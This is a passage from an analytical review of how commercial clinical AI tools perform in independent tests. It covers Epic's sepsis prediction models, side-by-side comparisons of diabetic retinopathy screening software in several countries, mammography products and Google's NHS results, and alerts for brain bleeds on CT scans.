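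A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model already missed two thirds of sepsis cases at a threshold of 6, and raising it could only have increased that number. The threshold of 6 was also within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic recommended. More importantly, neither objection explains the AUROC of 0.63, because an AUROC does not depend on the threshold and the first version's coefficients were the same at every hospital.

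Epic also denied that the model was secret. Administrators at customer hospitals could see the full formula and its inputs, and customers could find accuracy figures on an Epic website. This answers the concern that hospitals couldn't inspect what they were buying, but it doesn't help researchers outside those hospitals. The Michigan team had objected that the performance documents were confidential and had not been peer reviewed.

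In its reply, Epic said that its system had helped clinicians save thousands of lives, and cited a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina that linked the model to a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. This is presumably the study by Cull and colleagues, the only one Dutta and colleagues know of that shows a possible improvement in outcomes from the model. The published study compared patients before and after the hospital introduced the alert, and found that the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital were 44% lower afterward.

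Dutta and colleagues doubt the result because the study found its sepsis patients through billing codes. Suppose that before the alert a hospital codes 100 people as having sepsis and 20 die. The alert arrives as part of a campaign, staff become more watchful, and the hospital now also codes 50 people with milder cases, 2 of whom die. The death rate has fallen from 20% to about 15%, though nobody's chance of survival has changed. This effect may explain anywhere from a small part of the improvement to nearly all of it, and a before-and-after comparison can't show how much.

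### Epic's other models

Epic sells models for several other purposes, and Patel and colleagues collected all the outside tests they could find. They searched for peer-reviewed studies from January 2018 to August 2025 that reported an AUROC, and found 22. The table compares their pooled figures with Epic's.

| Epic model | Epic's AUROC | Outside AUROC, pooled | Outside studies | Lowest and highest outside result |
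|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 | 7 | 0.63 to 0.85 |
| Sepsis, first version | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 | 3 | 0.54 to 0.72 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 5 | 0.51 to 0.76 |
| End-of-life care index | 0.89 | 0.76 | 3 | 0.71 to 0.82 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 2 | 0.58 to 0.65 |
| Death in intensive care | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1 | single result |
| Admission from the emergency department | none given | 0.84 | 1 | single result |

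Epic's figures for deterioration and for death in intensive care held up. The others were too high by 0.03 to 0.15. Patel and colleagues single out sepsis, readmission and end-of-life care as the three models for which Epic's confidence interval lies wholly above theirs. This understates the problem with the missed-appointments model, which has the widest gap but no interval from Epic to compare, and overstates the problem with readmission, where the two intervals meet at 0.73 when rounded to two decimals.

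The table can help estimate how far to discount a vendor's claim, but several of its rows rest on very little evidence. Of the eleven outside results for sepsis, nine come from the nine-hospital study and two from Michigan, so the pooled 0.65 describes only two health systems. The two Michigan studies also cover overlapping periods, so the pooled figure probably counts many of the same hospital stays twice. It leaves out the 0.83 from the study by Cull and colleagues.

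The end-of-life row has a different weakness. Two of its three studies included only people with cancer, 2,154 in all, and found 0.73 and 0.71. The third included 215,731 people aged 65 or older and found 0.82. Patel and colleagues used a pooling method that assumes true performance differs between settings. When results disagree this much, the method gives a small study nearly as much weight as a very large one. This is reasonable for describing a typical setting, but a health system that wants to use the index for older people in general should look at the 0.82, which falls short of Epic's 0.89 by about half as much as the pooled figure does.

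Narrow patient groups also account for the readmission gap. Of the five studies, one covered people receiving antibiotics at home, one covered cancer patients and one came from a Swiss hospital. In the other two, the model scored 0.76, 0.72 and 0.72 at three Duke hospitals and 0.71 at one in Denver, an average of 0.73. Epic's number was therefore about right for ordinary American inpatients. Narrow patient groups do not explain the missed-appointments model's shortfall. It did better in its narrow group, people with HIV, than among 92,457 outpatients in one general health network, where its AUROC was 0.58.

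Heterogeneity (I²) was at least 93% for every pooled model. I² estimates how much of the variation among results reflects real differences between settings rather than chance. It runs high when studies are this large because chance then explains very little of the variation, so 93% does not by itself mean that the differences are big. The last column of the table is more useful to a hospital because it gives the range in which the hospital's own result could plausibly fall. The headline total of 2.3 million patients needs a small correction because it counts hospital stays in at least some studies, including 38,455 stays by 27,697 people in the 2021 Michigan study.

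In TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, an Epic spokesperson said that most of these studies had tested first-generation models, and that the finding that models benefit from local validation matched Epic's advice to customers. Most of the studies did test first-generation models, but many organizations were still using the first sepsis model in 2025.

### The second sepsis model

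The second version of Epic's sepsis model replaces the fixed formula with many decision trees, which a hospital can tune on its own records or use as supplied. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports the company's claimed AUROC as 0.83 to 0.86 across three sites, citing a Microsoft Teams meeting with Epic staff in February 2025. Dutta and colleagues, working from Epic's customer documentation, give the range as 0.84 to 0.88. Wong, who also led the 2021 study, tested the model with his colleagues on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, each of which had tuned it first.

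| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| PPV at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

Epic's claim held up, and the model exceeded it at two of the four sites. Epic's stated PPV of 14% to 20% at 60% sensitivity was also about right. The model outperformed the first version at every site. On the same patients, the first version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and its PPV at 60% sensitivity ranged from 7% to 14%. The leakage problem was mostly gone. When the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUROC fell by no more than 0.03 at any site.

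The alerts were live during this test, which could have inflated the model's results by prompting staff to order the cultures and antibiotics that define sepsis. But the recorded rate of sepsis did not change after the switch, and two Massachusetts tests that hid the scores from clinicians had similar results. Dutta and colleagues found 0.89 with a tuned model, and researchers at Tufts Medicine found 0.86 with an untuned one.

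A model with a good AUROC can still raise many false alarms. At Michigan's rates, 1,000 encounters would include 41 sepsis cases. The model would flag about 25 of them, along with roughly 163 people who did not have sepsis. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC of any site but a lower PPV than Oregon, whose AUROC was much worse, because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth.

The last row of the table affects how to read the 60%. Epic advises against relying on scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available yet, so the researchers left out patients who met the sepsis criteria during that hour without one. At Michigan this removed 30% of all sepsis cases, and catching 60% of the remaining 70% means catching 42% of the total. The equivalent figures at the other three sites are between 48% and 54%. Many of the excluded patients may have been so obviously ill on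 arrival that an alert would have added nothing, but hospitals should know that the 60% sensitivity figure leaves them out.

An alert threshold chosen at one hospital can perform very differently at another. To catch the same share of cases, Michigan had to alert at a score of 14 and Emory at 37. Epic suggests starting an evaluation at 25. That threshold would have missed well over 40% of cases at Michigan and caught more than 60% at Emory, with more false alarms.

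### One score per stay, or one per alert

The AUROCs given so far for the second model count each hospital stay once, but the software produces a new score every 15 minutes, and staff have to deal with each alert as it comes. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the same untuned model on 31,951 visits to Tufts Medicine's three hospitals in 2024. The AUROC was 0.86 when counted per stay and 0.62 when counted per prediction.

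For the per-stay figure, the researchers used one score per stay. This was the highest score in the eight hours before onset if the patient developed sepsis, and the highest score of the whole stay otherwise. For the per-prediction figure, they calculated an AUROC every hour, starting two hours after admission, by comparing each patient's highest score from the previous two hours with whether sepsis began in the next eight. They averaged these hourly figures, giving more weight to hours with more patients.

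An invented pair of patients shows why per-stay and per-prediction results differ. A woman spends four days in hospital and develops sepsis at hour 50. Her score is 30 at hour 3, drops below 10 for a day and a half, and climbs to 28 at hour 46. A man spends four hours in the emergency department, and his score never passes 5. The hospital's alert threshold is 25. Measured per stay, the woman counts as 28 and the man as 5, so the model ranks the pair correctly and gives no false alarm. Her alert at hour 3 is left out because it came more than eight hours before sepsis. Measured per prediction, that alert counts as false. All the hours in which she scored below 10 count too, and the low scores less than eight hours before sepsis count against the model.

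Short stays among patients without sepsis raise the per-stay figure further, because these patients have little time to set off a false alarm. At Tufts their median stay was 4.7 hours, against 6.8 days for patients with sepsis. Tuttle and colleagues argue that the usual per-stay method also mixes two incompatible time windows, eight hours for patients with sepsis and the entire stay for everyone else, so the resulting AUROC doesn't correspond to any decision clinicians make. They are right about the mismatch, but it doesn't always favor the model, since a patient without sepsis who stays for two weeks has two weeks in which to reach a high score.

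Other groups found a much smaller drop. Across the four health systems, the AUROC per prediction was 0.75 to 0.86 for sepsis within four hours, and in Dutta and colleagues' test it was 0.84 for sepsis within eight. Those hospitals, unlike Tufts, had tuned the model, which could explain part of the difference. The way the AUROC was calculated probably explains some of the rest. At Tufts, 72% of sepsis cases began within 12 hours of arrival, and scores were far more likely to cross the threshold in the first two hours than later. Pooling predictions from all hours therefore raises the AUROC, because the model gives high scores early in the stay, when sepsis is most common. Comparing patients only with others at the same hour removes this advantage. The model then has the harder task of distinguishing, for example, which patients who have all been in hospital for ten hours will become septic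 by hour 18.

The change in positive predictive value (PPV) matters more to staff. At the threshold of 25, PPV was 14.5% when calculated per stay, or six false alarms for each correct one, and 4% when calculated per prediction, or 24 false alarms for each correct one. Wong and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern. At their 60% thresholds, staff would have had to respond to 21 to 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis that began within 12 hours, but only 4 to 8 if any later sepsis in the same stay counted.

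The figure a hospital needs depends on how it uses the score. If crossing the threshold puts a patient on a watch list for the rest of the stay, the per-stay PPV is a fair guide to the workload. If each crossing interrupts a nurse who must decide whether to call a doctor now, the per-prediction PPV is the relevant figure, and a nurse who has dismissed 24 alerts in a row may not check the twenty-fifth carefully.

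Hospitals often try to limit the interruptions by muting alerts for some hours after the first. Wong and colleagues (2026) simulated an eight-hour mute and found that it cut the number of alerts substantially without making them more accurate. When Tuttle and colleagues did the same, the AUROC per prediction fell to 0.53. They explain that patients who later develop sepsis often set off a false alarm early on, and the mute then hides the alert that comes closer to onset. That seems a real hazard, but 0.53 may exaggerate it, because muting an alert matters only if staff have forgotten about the patient since the first one, and a hospital can design its response to prevent that.

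The Tufts results by age deserve more attention than the overall results. More than half of the sepsis cases were in patients over 69, and the model's per-stay AUROC for them was 0.75, compared with 0.86 overall. It flagged almost a third of the patients over 69 who never developed sepsis.

### Sepsis models from other developers

Evidence on other companies' sepsis software is thinner. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) reports an independent test of a commercial model for children in two emergency departments of one large pediatric health system. When a child's score crossed the threshold, an alert interrupted the nurse, and clinicians then met briefly in a "sepsis huddle". The model was substantially less accurate than the vendor had reported. The researchers used definitions that accounted for the threshold and the timing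 of the alert. Vendors commonly use less strict measures, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean the vendor miscalculated.

Care still got somewhat faster after the hospitals introduced the model. The average time to a first dose of fluids fell by 16.7 minutes, and the time to a first antibiotic fell from 112 to 102 minutes, a change of borderline statistical significance. Deaths within 30 days went from 45 of 741 children with sepsis (6.1%) to 52 of 1,114 (4.7%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The share of visits recorded as sepsis also rose, from 0.28% to 0.34%, so the later group may have included milder cases, as in the Epic mortality study. Still, a model that is less accurate than advertised can be worth having if it prompts a useful routine. It is hard to know how much of the gain came from the software rather than the huddles.

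Duke Health, Duke University's health system, built its own model, Sepsis Watch, and its performance held up elsewhere. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested it on 205,005 emergency department encounters at four sites of Summa Health, a community health system, and found AUROCs between 0.906 and 0.960. That range is much narrower than the first Epic model's, which was 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals.

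The developers of Sepsis Watch ran this external validation, so it isn't an independent test. Emergency department patients are also easy to rank by risk, and Epic's second model reached 0.90 on scores from emergency departments in Massachusetts. The area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the PPV averaged over all levels of sensitivity, was 0.18 to 0.25 for Sepsis Watch and 0.24 for Epic's second model in Massachusetts under one definition of sepsis. This measure depends on how common sepsis is, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they don't suggest that Sepsis Watch's alerts would be correct much more often.

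### Whether local testing should replace outside testing

The spread from 0.54 to 0.72 in the nine-hospital study supports Van Calster and colleagues' view that one validation proves little about other hospitals. Building on that view, Patel and colleagues advise that, at a minimum, a hospital should run a model silently on its own patients before anyone sees an alert, and should budget for a full local study and continued monitoring. It should also consider tuning the model. By this reasoning, hospitals should ask for repeated local checks instead of a single external validation, however good.

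The thresholds of 14 and 37 are probably the best evidence that hospitals need to test the software on their own patients, because no outside study could have given Michigan or Emory the right number. Results can also go out of date. Epic trained its first model on records that were at least three years old when it went on sale, and a result from 2019 may not hold in 2026. Houston shows what can happen without local testing. Its county hospitals switched the alert on in December 2022, almost two years before published evidence showed that its median warning time was zero.

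But local checks are better at showing whether a product fits a hospital than whether the product has a flaw. Kamran and colleagues showed at a single hospital that the first model relied on clinicians' own orders, a finding useful to every hospital that ran it. A local team comparing alerts with later diagnoses could easily have gotten a figure close to the 0.87 and been satisfied. Hospitals also have little reason to publish what they find, and one that has already paid for a system and trained its staff on it may judge it less strictly.

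Small hospitals have a more basic problem, which is that they see too few patients to test or tune the software quickly. The two critical access hospitals in the Massachusetts system, a category of small and mostly rural hospitals, together had 11,215 eligible visits and 102 sepsis cases in five and a half months. At that rate, one such hospital would need about a year to collect 100 cases, the low end of what Van Calster and colleagues suggest for a validation, and nearly two years to collect 200. Epic recommends at least 35,000 encounters for tuning the second model, which would take almost three years. By then the early records would be out of date, and the hospital would have to start collecting data again to monitor the tuned model.

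Monitoring also gets harder once alerts are live, even for large hospitals. An alert may lead a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics for someone who did not need them, and if the hospital's definition of sepsis includes those orders, the false alarm is counted as correct. If early treatment instead stops a patient's organs from failing, that patient may never meet the definition, and an alert that helped is counted as a mistake. Wong and colleagues (2026) would have preferred to test both versions silently but couldn't, because the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care. Local tests are therefore best done before the alerts are turned on, when they can't affect the results.

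In an editorial published with the 2021 study and quoted by Fierce Healthcare, doctors at the University of California, San Francisco and Kaiser Permanente called for health systems to employ data scientists for local evaluation. They also warned that more complex models might make local validation impossible, and that developers would then have to publish performance, inputs and settings, or supply code and data on request. Epic's second model is more complex than its first, and the figures for it that Wong and colleagues (2026) cite came from a video call.

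Local testing is therefore worth adding to independent external validation, at least at hospitals with enough patients and staff to do it properly. External validation still has to come first, because it can catch a design flaw before hundreds of hospitals buy the product, and because small hospitals may have no other evidence. Small hospitals would often run the model untuned, so the Tufts test is more relevant to them than the four-system study, even though the Tufts result per prediction is much less encouraging.

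## Imaging products tested side by side on the same patients

Each test of Epic's sepsis models covered one vendor's software. A hospital choosing between vendors would have to compare an AUROC from Michigan with one measured elsewhere on different patients, perhaps with a different definition of the disease. Researchers can avoid this problem when they test imaging software, because many products can read the same image file. They collect images that no vendor used in development, run every vendor's finished product on all of them, and score the results against one set of correct answers, called the reference standard.

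When products are tested side by side, the patients, the cameras and the treatment of unreadable images are the same for all of them, so any difference in the results must come from the products or their settings. Each vendor chooses its own alert threshold, so two products that rank patients equally well can have very different results if one vendor chose to miss as few cases as possible and the other to keep false alarms down. Investigators can correct for this if the products give scores, but many give only a yes or a no.

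### Seven unnamed products and 23,724 veterans

Lee, Yanagihara and colleagues (2021), in *Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study*, used 311,604 retinal photographs of veterans screened in Seattle or Atlanta between 2006 and 2018. They invited 23 companies, and five took part with a total of seven algorithms. Each company sent a workstation loaded with a locked copy of its software, which ran without an internet connection. The companies could find out beforehand which cameras and image formats the hospitals used and adjust their software to match.

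Sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86% and specificity from 60% to 84%, measured against the grades VA staff originally gave. UW Medicine's press release, *AI algorithms detect diabetic eye disease inconsistently*, concluded that the algorithms "don't perform as well as they claim".

The scoring partly explains the lowest of these figures. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the VA refers patients with any retinopathy, while many health systems refer only from the moderate stage. They also counted unreadable photographs as cases needing referral. Of the 8,465 visits counted as positive, 3,861 (46%) were included because their photographs were unreadable, not because they showed disease. If a product could read one of these photographs and found a healthy eye, that result lowered its measured sensitivity.

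A smaller comparison is more reliable. Eye specialists regraded 735 of the visits without seeing the original grades, and Lee and colleagues measured both the VA graders and the software against the new grades. The VA graders had a sensitivity of 82% and a specificity of 84%. One algorithm, labelled G, came close to both figures. Algorithms E and F caught more cases (93%) but raised more false alarms. Algorithm A missed 11 of 43 cases (25.6%) of proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced stage, in which fragile new blood vessels can bleed and cause blindness. The VA graders missed none. With so few cases, Algorithm A's true miss rate could be between about 15% and 40%, but even 15% would be dangerous.

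Nobody outside the study can tell which company makes algorithm A. Lee and colleagues named the five companies (Eyenuk, Retina-AI Health, Airdoc, Retmarker and OphtAI) but had agreed to hide which company made which algorithm, to encourage companies to take part.

### Eight named products in London

Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test with data from the English screening programme, and they named the products. For *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*, they invited 25 companies whose products had, or might soon have, the European approval that medical software needs. Eight accepted, and the researchers ran all their products on 1.2 million photographs from 201,438 screening visits in north-east London in 2021 and 2022. The National Health Service (NHS) and two charities paid for the work, and the vendors never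 saw the human grades.

The researchers intended software to read every set of photographs first, with human graders looking only at those it flagged. The reference standard was the final human grade. "Referable" disease, which sends a patient to an eye hospital, meant moderate retinopathy or worse, or any damage to the macula, the part of the retina used for detailed vision. The table leaves out photographs that the human graders could not read.

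| Product | Sensitivity, referable disease | Specificity | Sensitivity, White patients | Black patients | South Asian patients | Sensitivity, proliferative disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRISTi (Artelus) | 87.2% | 56.0% | 91.0% | 83.9% | 86.4% | 98.7% |
| EyeArt (Eyenuk) | 98.2% | 60.2% | 97.8% | 98.5% | 98.3% | 99.4% |
| EyeCheckup | 95.8% | 39.9% | 96.4% | 94.2% | 96.1% | 97.5% |
| MONA | 84.2% | 86.5% | 82.5% | 84.0% | 84.6% | 96.8% |
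| NEC | 98.7% | 30.5% | 99.1% | 98.2% | 98.6% | 99.5% |
| OphtAI | 89.8% | 74.5% | 92.4% | 87.4% | 89.3% | 95.8% |
| Remidio | 87.0% | 80.9% | 87.8% | 85.3% | 87.1% | 97.1% |
| Retmarker | 83.7% | 75.4% | 87.6% | 80.3% | 82.8% | 97.7% |

NEC's product has the highest sensitivity, but it would have sent 74% of all visits to human graders, compared with 23% for MONA. Much of that difference may come from the thresholds. EyeArt has higher sensitivity and specificity than DRISTi and EyeCheckup, and MONA and Remidio each beat Retmarker on both measures. On these figures, a buyer could rule out DRISTi, EyeCheckup and Retmarker, three of the eight products, without deciding how to weigh missed cases against false alarms.

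England requires its human graders to exceed 85% sensitivity and 80% specificity. Only Remidio's product meets both requirements, and if unreadable photographs count as needing referral, its sensitivity falls to 80.3%, below the required level. Rudnicka and colleagues argue that the specificity requirement matters less for software when a human reviews every positive result. That is fair, but less specific software still saves less work.

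Rudnicka and colleagues conclude that all eight products did as well as or better than the program's first-stage human graders at detecting moderate or worse retinopathy. This conclusion depends on which figure they use for the graders. The graders marked 95.8% of proliferative cases as referable, and every product matched that. But a positive result from the software meant only that it had found some sign of retinopathy or could not read the image, and the graders found some retinopathy in 98.4% of the same cases. Only DRISTi, EyeArt and NEC matched that higher rate. The comparison also favors the graders somewhat, because a second person checked only a tenth of the visits they had passed as clear, so some of their misses went undetected.

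For the advanced stages, each product's sensitivity usually varied by less than two percentage points between ethnic groups. The gaps were wider for referable disease as a whole, three quarters of which was mild retinopathy with macular damage, a category on which human graders often disagree. DRISTi caught 91% of cases in White patients and 84% in Black patients. Among patients without referable disease, it wrongly flagged 54% of White patients and 38% of Black patients. In effect, its threshold was lower for White patients, perhaps because pigmentation at the back of the eye changes how the photograph looks. EyeArt had the opposite pattern in its false alarms, flagging 36% of White patients and 48% of Black patients without referable disease. Age made more difference than ethnicity for some products. MONA caught 90% of cases in people under 30 and 76% in people aged 75 or over, whose cataracts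 and small pupils make photographs harder to read.

### The case for naming products

In *Independent and openly reported head-to-head comparative validation studies of AI medical devices*, which appeared as a comment alongside the London results, Cleland, Tufail and colleagues (2025) objected to the secrecy of the veterans study. They compared it to a cancer trial in which one drug prolongs survival but nobody may learn which one. Several of them also worked on the London study, so their praise for it counts for little, but that doesn't weaken their argument against secrecy. Hospitals using algorithm A in 2021 could not tell from the published results that it was the one they were using.

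Cleland and colleagues propose that investigators first define a use, such as triage in a national screening programme, and then search systematically for every approved product meant for that use, not just the ones they already know. They also want regulators to run searchable databases of approved devices to make this search easier. The test images must be new to every vendor, carry reliable grades and represent the people the programme serves. They must also include enough of the most dangerous cases, and enough patients from groups with poor health outcomes, to measure accuracy for each.

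Before the test, investigators set the sensitivity and specificity a product must reach and register the study, as they would a drug trial. Only companies that agree to be named in the published results may take part, and the investigators publish a list of every company they invited. Reviewers could see the paper with company names removed, to avoid conflicts of interest. The investigators repeat the test as new products and versions appear.

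Companies with weak products may avoid side-by-side tests, and some companies did withdraw from the London study. According to its *Supplementary appendix*, they said that they were not confident their software would do well on these images, that they couldn't deliver it within six months, or that it didn't produce results specific to diabetic retinopathy. Airdoc and Retina-AI Health, which had taken part in the veterans study with their results anonymized, were invited to London but are not among the eight companies tested. The eight results therefore probably make the market as a whole look better than it is.

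But anonymity did not bring in more companies. Five of 23 joined the anonymous VA study, and eight of 25 joined the London study, which named them. The comparison isn't clean, because London offered companies a chance to impress a national buyer and the VA study did not clearly offer as much. That difference suggests large buyers could raise participation by refusing to consider products whose makers decline a named test. Cleland and colleagues ask only that policymakers recommend such studies when buying.

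### Cameras, patients and the order of the ranking

The products did better overall in Atlanta than in Seattle, and photo quality explains much of the difference. Staff in Atlanta dilated every patient's pupils with eye drops and retook poor photographs, and 2.5% of visits ended with unreadable images. Seattle did not routinely dilate pupils, and 16.2% of visits there ended with unreadable images.

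The algorithms' alerts were correct less often in Atlanta, with a PPV of 25% to 39%, than in Seattle, where it was 42% to 63%. Lee and colleagues attribute this to prevalence, because 30% of Seattle visits counted as positive and only 15% of Atlanta visits did. But those shares include visits with unreadable photographs. Retinopathy itself was nearly as common in Atlanta (12.3% of visits) as in Seattle (13.7%), so Seattle's higher PPV mostly reflects the number of unreadable photographs that the researchers scored as correct referrals.

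The ranking of products can also change with the setting. In August 2026, Cleland and his colleagues published a comparison of four named products on 2,068 photographs of 689 people in the Kilimanjaro region of Tanzania, which the International Centre for Eye Health summarizes in *Comparing AI Models for Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* (2026). Remidio's software had the highest sensitivity, at 93.7%, followed by SELENA+ at 91.8%, MONA at 89.5% and OphtAI at 83.9%. Three of these products were also tested in London, where, with unreadable photographs counted in the same way, OphtAI ranked first at 83.5%, followed by Remidio at 80.3% and MONA at 75.2%.

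Part of the general rise in Tanzania comes from case mix. A quarter of the referable cases there were proliferative, compared with 8% in London, and advanced disease is easier to see. Case mix does not explain why OphtAI alone failed to gain. Different cameras, software versions or thresholds could explain it, but the summary doesn't specify which applied. The study was not designed to identify the best product, and the change in order between the two sites is a good reason not to treat London's ranking as permanent.

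Voets and colleagues had been unable to rebuild Google's eye model. In *A Real-World Comparison of Three Deep-Learning Systems for Diabetic Retinopathy*, Drinkwater, Li and colleagues (2025) tested its commercial descendant, ARDA, alongside RetCAD and SELENA+ on 188 photographs from a mobile clinic in remote Western Australia. Most of the 94 patients were First Nations people. ARDA detected all 39 referable cases, with a specificity of 94.8%. With so few cases, its true sensitivity could be as low as 91%, but that is still much closer to Google's claim than the result of the rebuilding attempt. The settings Voets and colleagues lacked and their use of single-source images now look like a better explanation for their shortfall than an error in Google's 2016 paper.

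The next table compares the named products' results with earlier published figures, where available. The earlier EyeArt figure comes from the clinical trial that preceded its American clearance, as reported in the review *Artificial Intelligence in Diabetic Retinopathy and Diabetic Macular Edema*. Drinkwater and colleagues collected the earlier results for the other products, some from the developers and some from outsiders.

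| Product | Earlier sensitivity / specificity | Side-by-side sensitivity / specificity |
|---|---|---|
| ARDA (Google) | 89–98% / 92–95% | 100% / 95% (Australia) |
| RetCAD, version 2 | 95–97% / 92–94% | 97% / 97% (Australia) |
| SELENA+ | 91% / 92% | 92% / 81% (Australia), 92% / 73% (Tanzania) |
| EyeArt | 96% / 88% | 98% / 60% (London) |

Sensitivity held up in every row, and specificity fell for two of the four products. The EyeArt row exaggerates the fall, because the London researchers counted any sign of retinopathy as a positive result, and EyeArt flagged 84.5% of people with mild disease that does not need referral. But it also flagged 26% of people with no retinopathy, so its specificity was below 88% even in that group. Six of the eight London products had a second approved threshold that raised fewer false alarms but missed more referable disease.

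Drinkwater and colleagues found that SELENA+ had a specificity of 90% among First Nations patients, whom the training images represented least, and 67% among other Australians. These results count against their suggestion that the product lost specificity in Australia because its developers had trained it largely on photographs of Chinese people. The camera or the single photograph per eye seems at least as likely a cause. SELENA+ also rejected 24 of the 188 photographs as unreadable, but the ophthalmologists could grade 13 of those. ARDA rejected four, none of which the ophthalmologists could grade. The main accuracy figures exclude rejected photographs, so a product can score higher by rejecting difficult ones.

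### Mammography products in Stockholm

*External Evaluation of 3 Commercial Artificial Intelligence Algorithms for Independent Assessment* (Salim, Wåhlin and Dembrower, 2020), the best-known comparison of mammography software, tested three commercial products on past mammograms from 8,805 women screened at a Stockholm hospital. Of these women, 739 had a cancer diagnosis at screening or within a year. Each product gave a score, so the researchers could set every threshold to match the radiologists' specificity of 96.6% and compare sensitivity alone. This avoided the threshold problem that makes the London figures hard to interpret.

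One product caught 81.9% of the cancers, slightly more than the first radiologist to read each mammogram (77.4%) or the second (80.1%). The other two products caught 67.0% and 67.4%. The small difference in AUROC (0.956 versus 0.922 and 0.920) corresponded to roughly 15 more cancers caught out of every 100. Recalling a woman if either the best product or the first radiologist found her mammogram suspicious raised sensitivity to 88.6% and lowered specificity to 93.0%.

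Radiologists had found 84% of these cancers at screening, which favors them in any comparison, so the best product's result is more impressive than it looks. The sample also included extra cancer cases, so 8% of the women had cancer, compared with less than 1% in ordinary screening. This doesn't bias sensitivity or specificity, but it means the results can't provide a realistic PPV.

The products appear only as AI-1, AI-2 and AI-3. Lunit, a South Korean company that sells mammography software, lists the study among the publications on its website, but the entry does not identify which product is Lunit's. A hospital using one of the two weaker products could not tell from the paper that its product had performed worse.

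### Google's mammography system after 2020

In 2020, Google claimed that its system for reading mammograms produced fewer false positives and fewer false negatives than the first radiologist to read each scan in Britain. Two linked papers published in *Nature Cancer* in March 2026 reported tests of a later version in the NHS. The larger test used mammograms taken in 2015 and 2016 from 115,973 women at five screening services, with 39 months of follow-up.

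| Compared with the first radiologist | 2020 claim (Britain) | 2026 result |
|---|---|---|
| False negative rate | 2.7 points lower | 10.4 points lower |
| False positive rate | 1.2 points lower | 0.9 points higher |

Google's system did better than the company originally claimed on missed cancers and worse on false alarms. Its sensitivity was 54.1%, against 43.7% for the first radiologist, and its specificity was 94.3%, against 95.2%. Both sensitivities look low because the researchers counted every cancer diagnosed within 39 months of the mammogram, including some that were probably invisible or absent at the time. The 0.9-point shortfall in specificity was well within the five-point margin the researchers had set in advance.

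ICT&health's *AI matches radiologists in breast cancer screening study* reports the same gain as a rise from 7.54 to 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women when the system worked alongside a radiologist. But the ratio of 9.33 to 7.54 equals the ratio of the two sensitivities, which suggests that 9.33 is the rate for the system alone. Per 1,000 women, the system flagged about 1.8 more cancers than the first radiologist and about 9 more women who did not have cancer, or about five extra false alarms for each extra cancer.

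Those flags are also not yet diagnoses, because when two readers disagree, British services send the mammogram to a third, who can overrule the software. According to Digital Health's *Google AI outperforms human doctors in detecting breast cancer*, radiologists disagreed with the system more often than with each other. In a separate part of the research, covering 50,000 women, the system acted as the third reader and did about as well as human third readers. The total workload fell despite the extra disagreements, according to HospiMedica's *AI boosts breast cancer detection and cuts screening workload*.

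The other main part of the research ran the system on 9,266 current cases at 12 sites without affecting anyone's care. Its recall rate remained higher than the human readers' even after the researchers made an adjustment. The results from the five services also depended on tuning. Google Research's *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* explains that the team set the threshold separately at each service to allow for differences in patients and in how readers worked. A service that used a threshold set elsewhere might get quite different results, as Scottish researchers found when they first ran Mia on Hologic machines.

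The test was still not independent. Imperial College London's *New research conducted using Google AI can match or exceed radiologists* lists Google among the organizations that conducted the research, along with three universities and several NHS hospital trusts. Google also has a financial interest in the system. It licensed the system to iCAD, a breast-imaging company, in 2022 and extended the deal to 20 years in 2023, according to the newsletter article *AI Mammogram Diagnosis Under Real-World Conditions*. The 2026 figures are still considerably stronger evidence than the 2020 ones because of the hospitals' involvement and the long follow-up. England's EDITH trial may produce better evidence. It will compare several companies' tools and, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026), involve nearly 700,000 women.

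### Brain bleeds on CT scans

Software that looks for bleeding inside the skull on CT scans is meant to move urgent scans to the front of the radiologist's queue, so high sensitivity is little evidence that it helps. Savage and colleagues (2024) prospectively tested a commercial product of this kind on nearly 10,000 head scans at one American hospital. The radiologists first worked without seeing the software's results, and in a later period a pop-up alerted them to suspected bleeds.

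The alerts made no useful difference. In both periods, radiologists caught about 99% of the bleeds, and reports on scans that showed a bleed took about two and a half hours on average. The radiologists raised slightly more false alarms with the software. The two periods fell in different months, so changes in staffing or patient numbers could have hidden a small benefit. A hospital with no specialist on duty at night also has more to gain than one whose radiologists already miss almost nothing. A side-by-side test of accuracy could not have predicted this result, however many products it included, because it would have left out the radiologists and the queue of scans waiting to be read.

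## Chatbots and diagnostic language models tested by companies and by others

A chatbot gives free-text advice on whatever complaint a person types in, and often no later event shows whether the advice was right, whereas researchers can check the score from mammogram-reading software against a later biopsy. Developers have therefore mostly tested chatbots on written cases with known answers and compared them with doctors working on the same cases. The results depend heavily on which doctors are used for comparison and who grades the answers.

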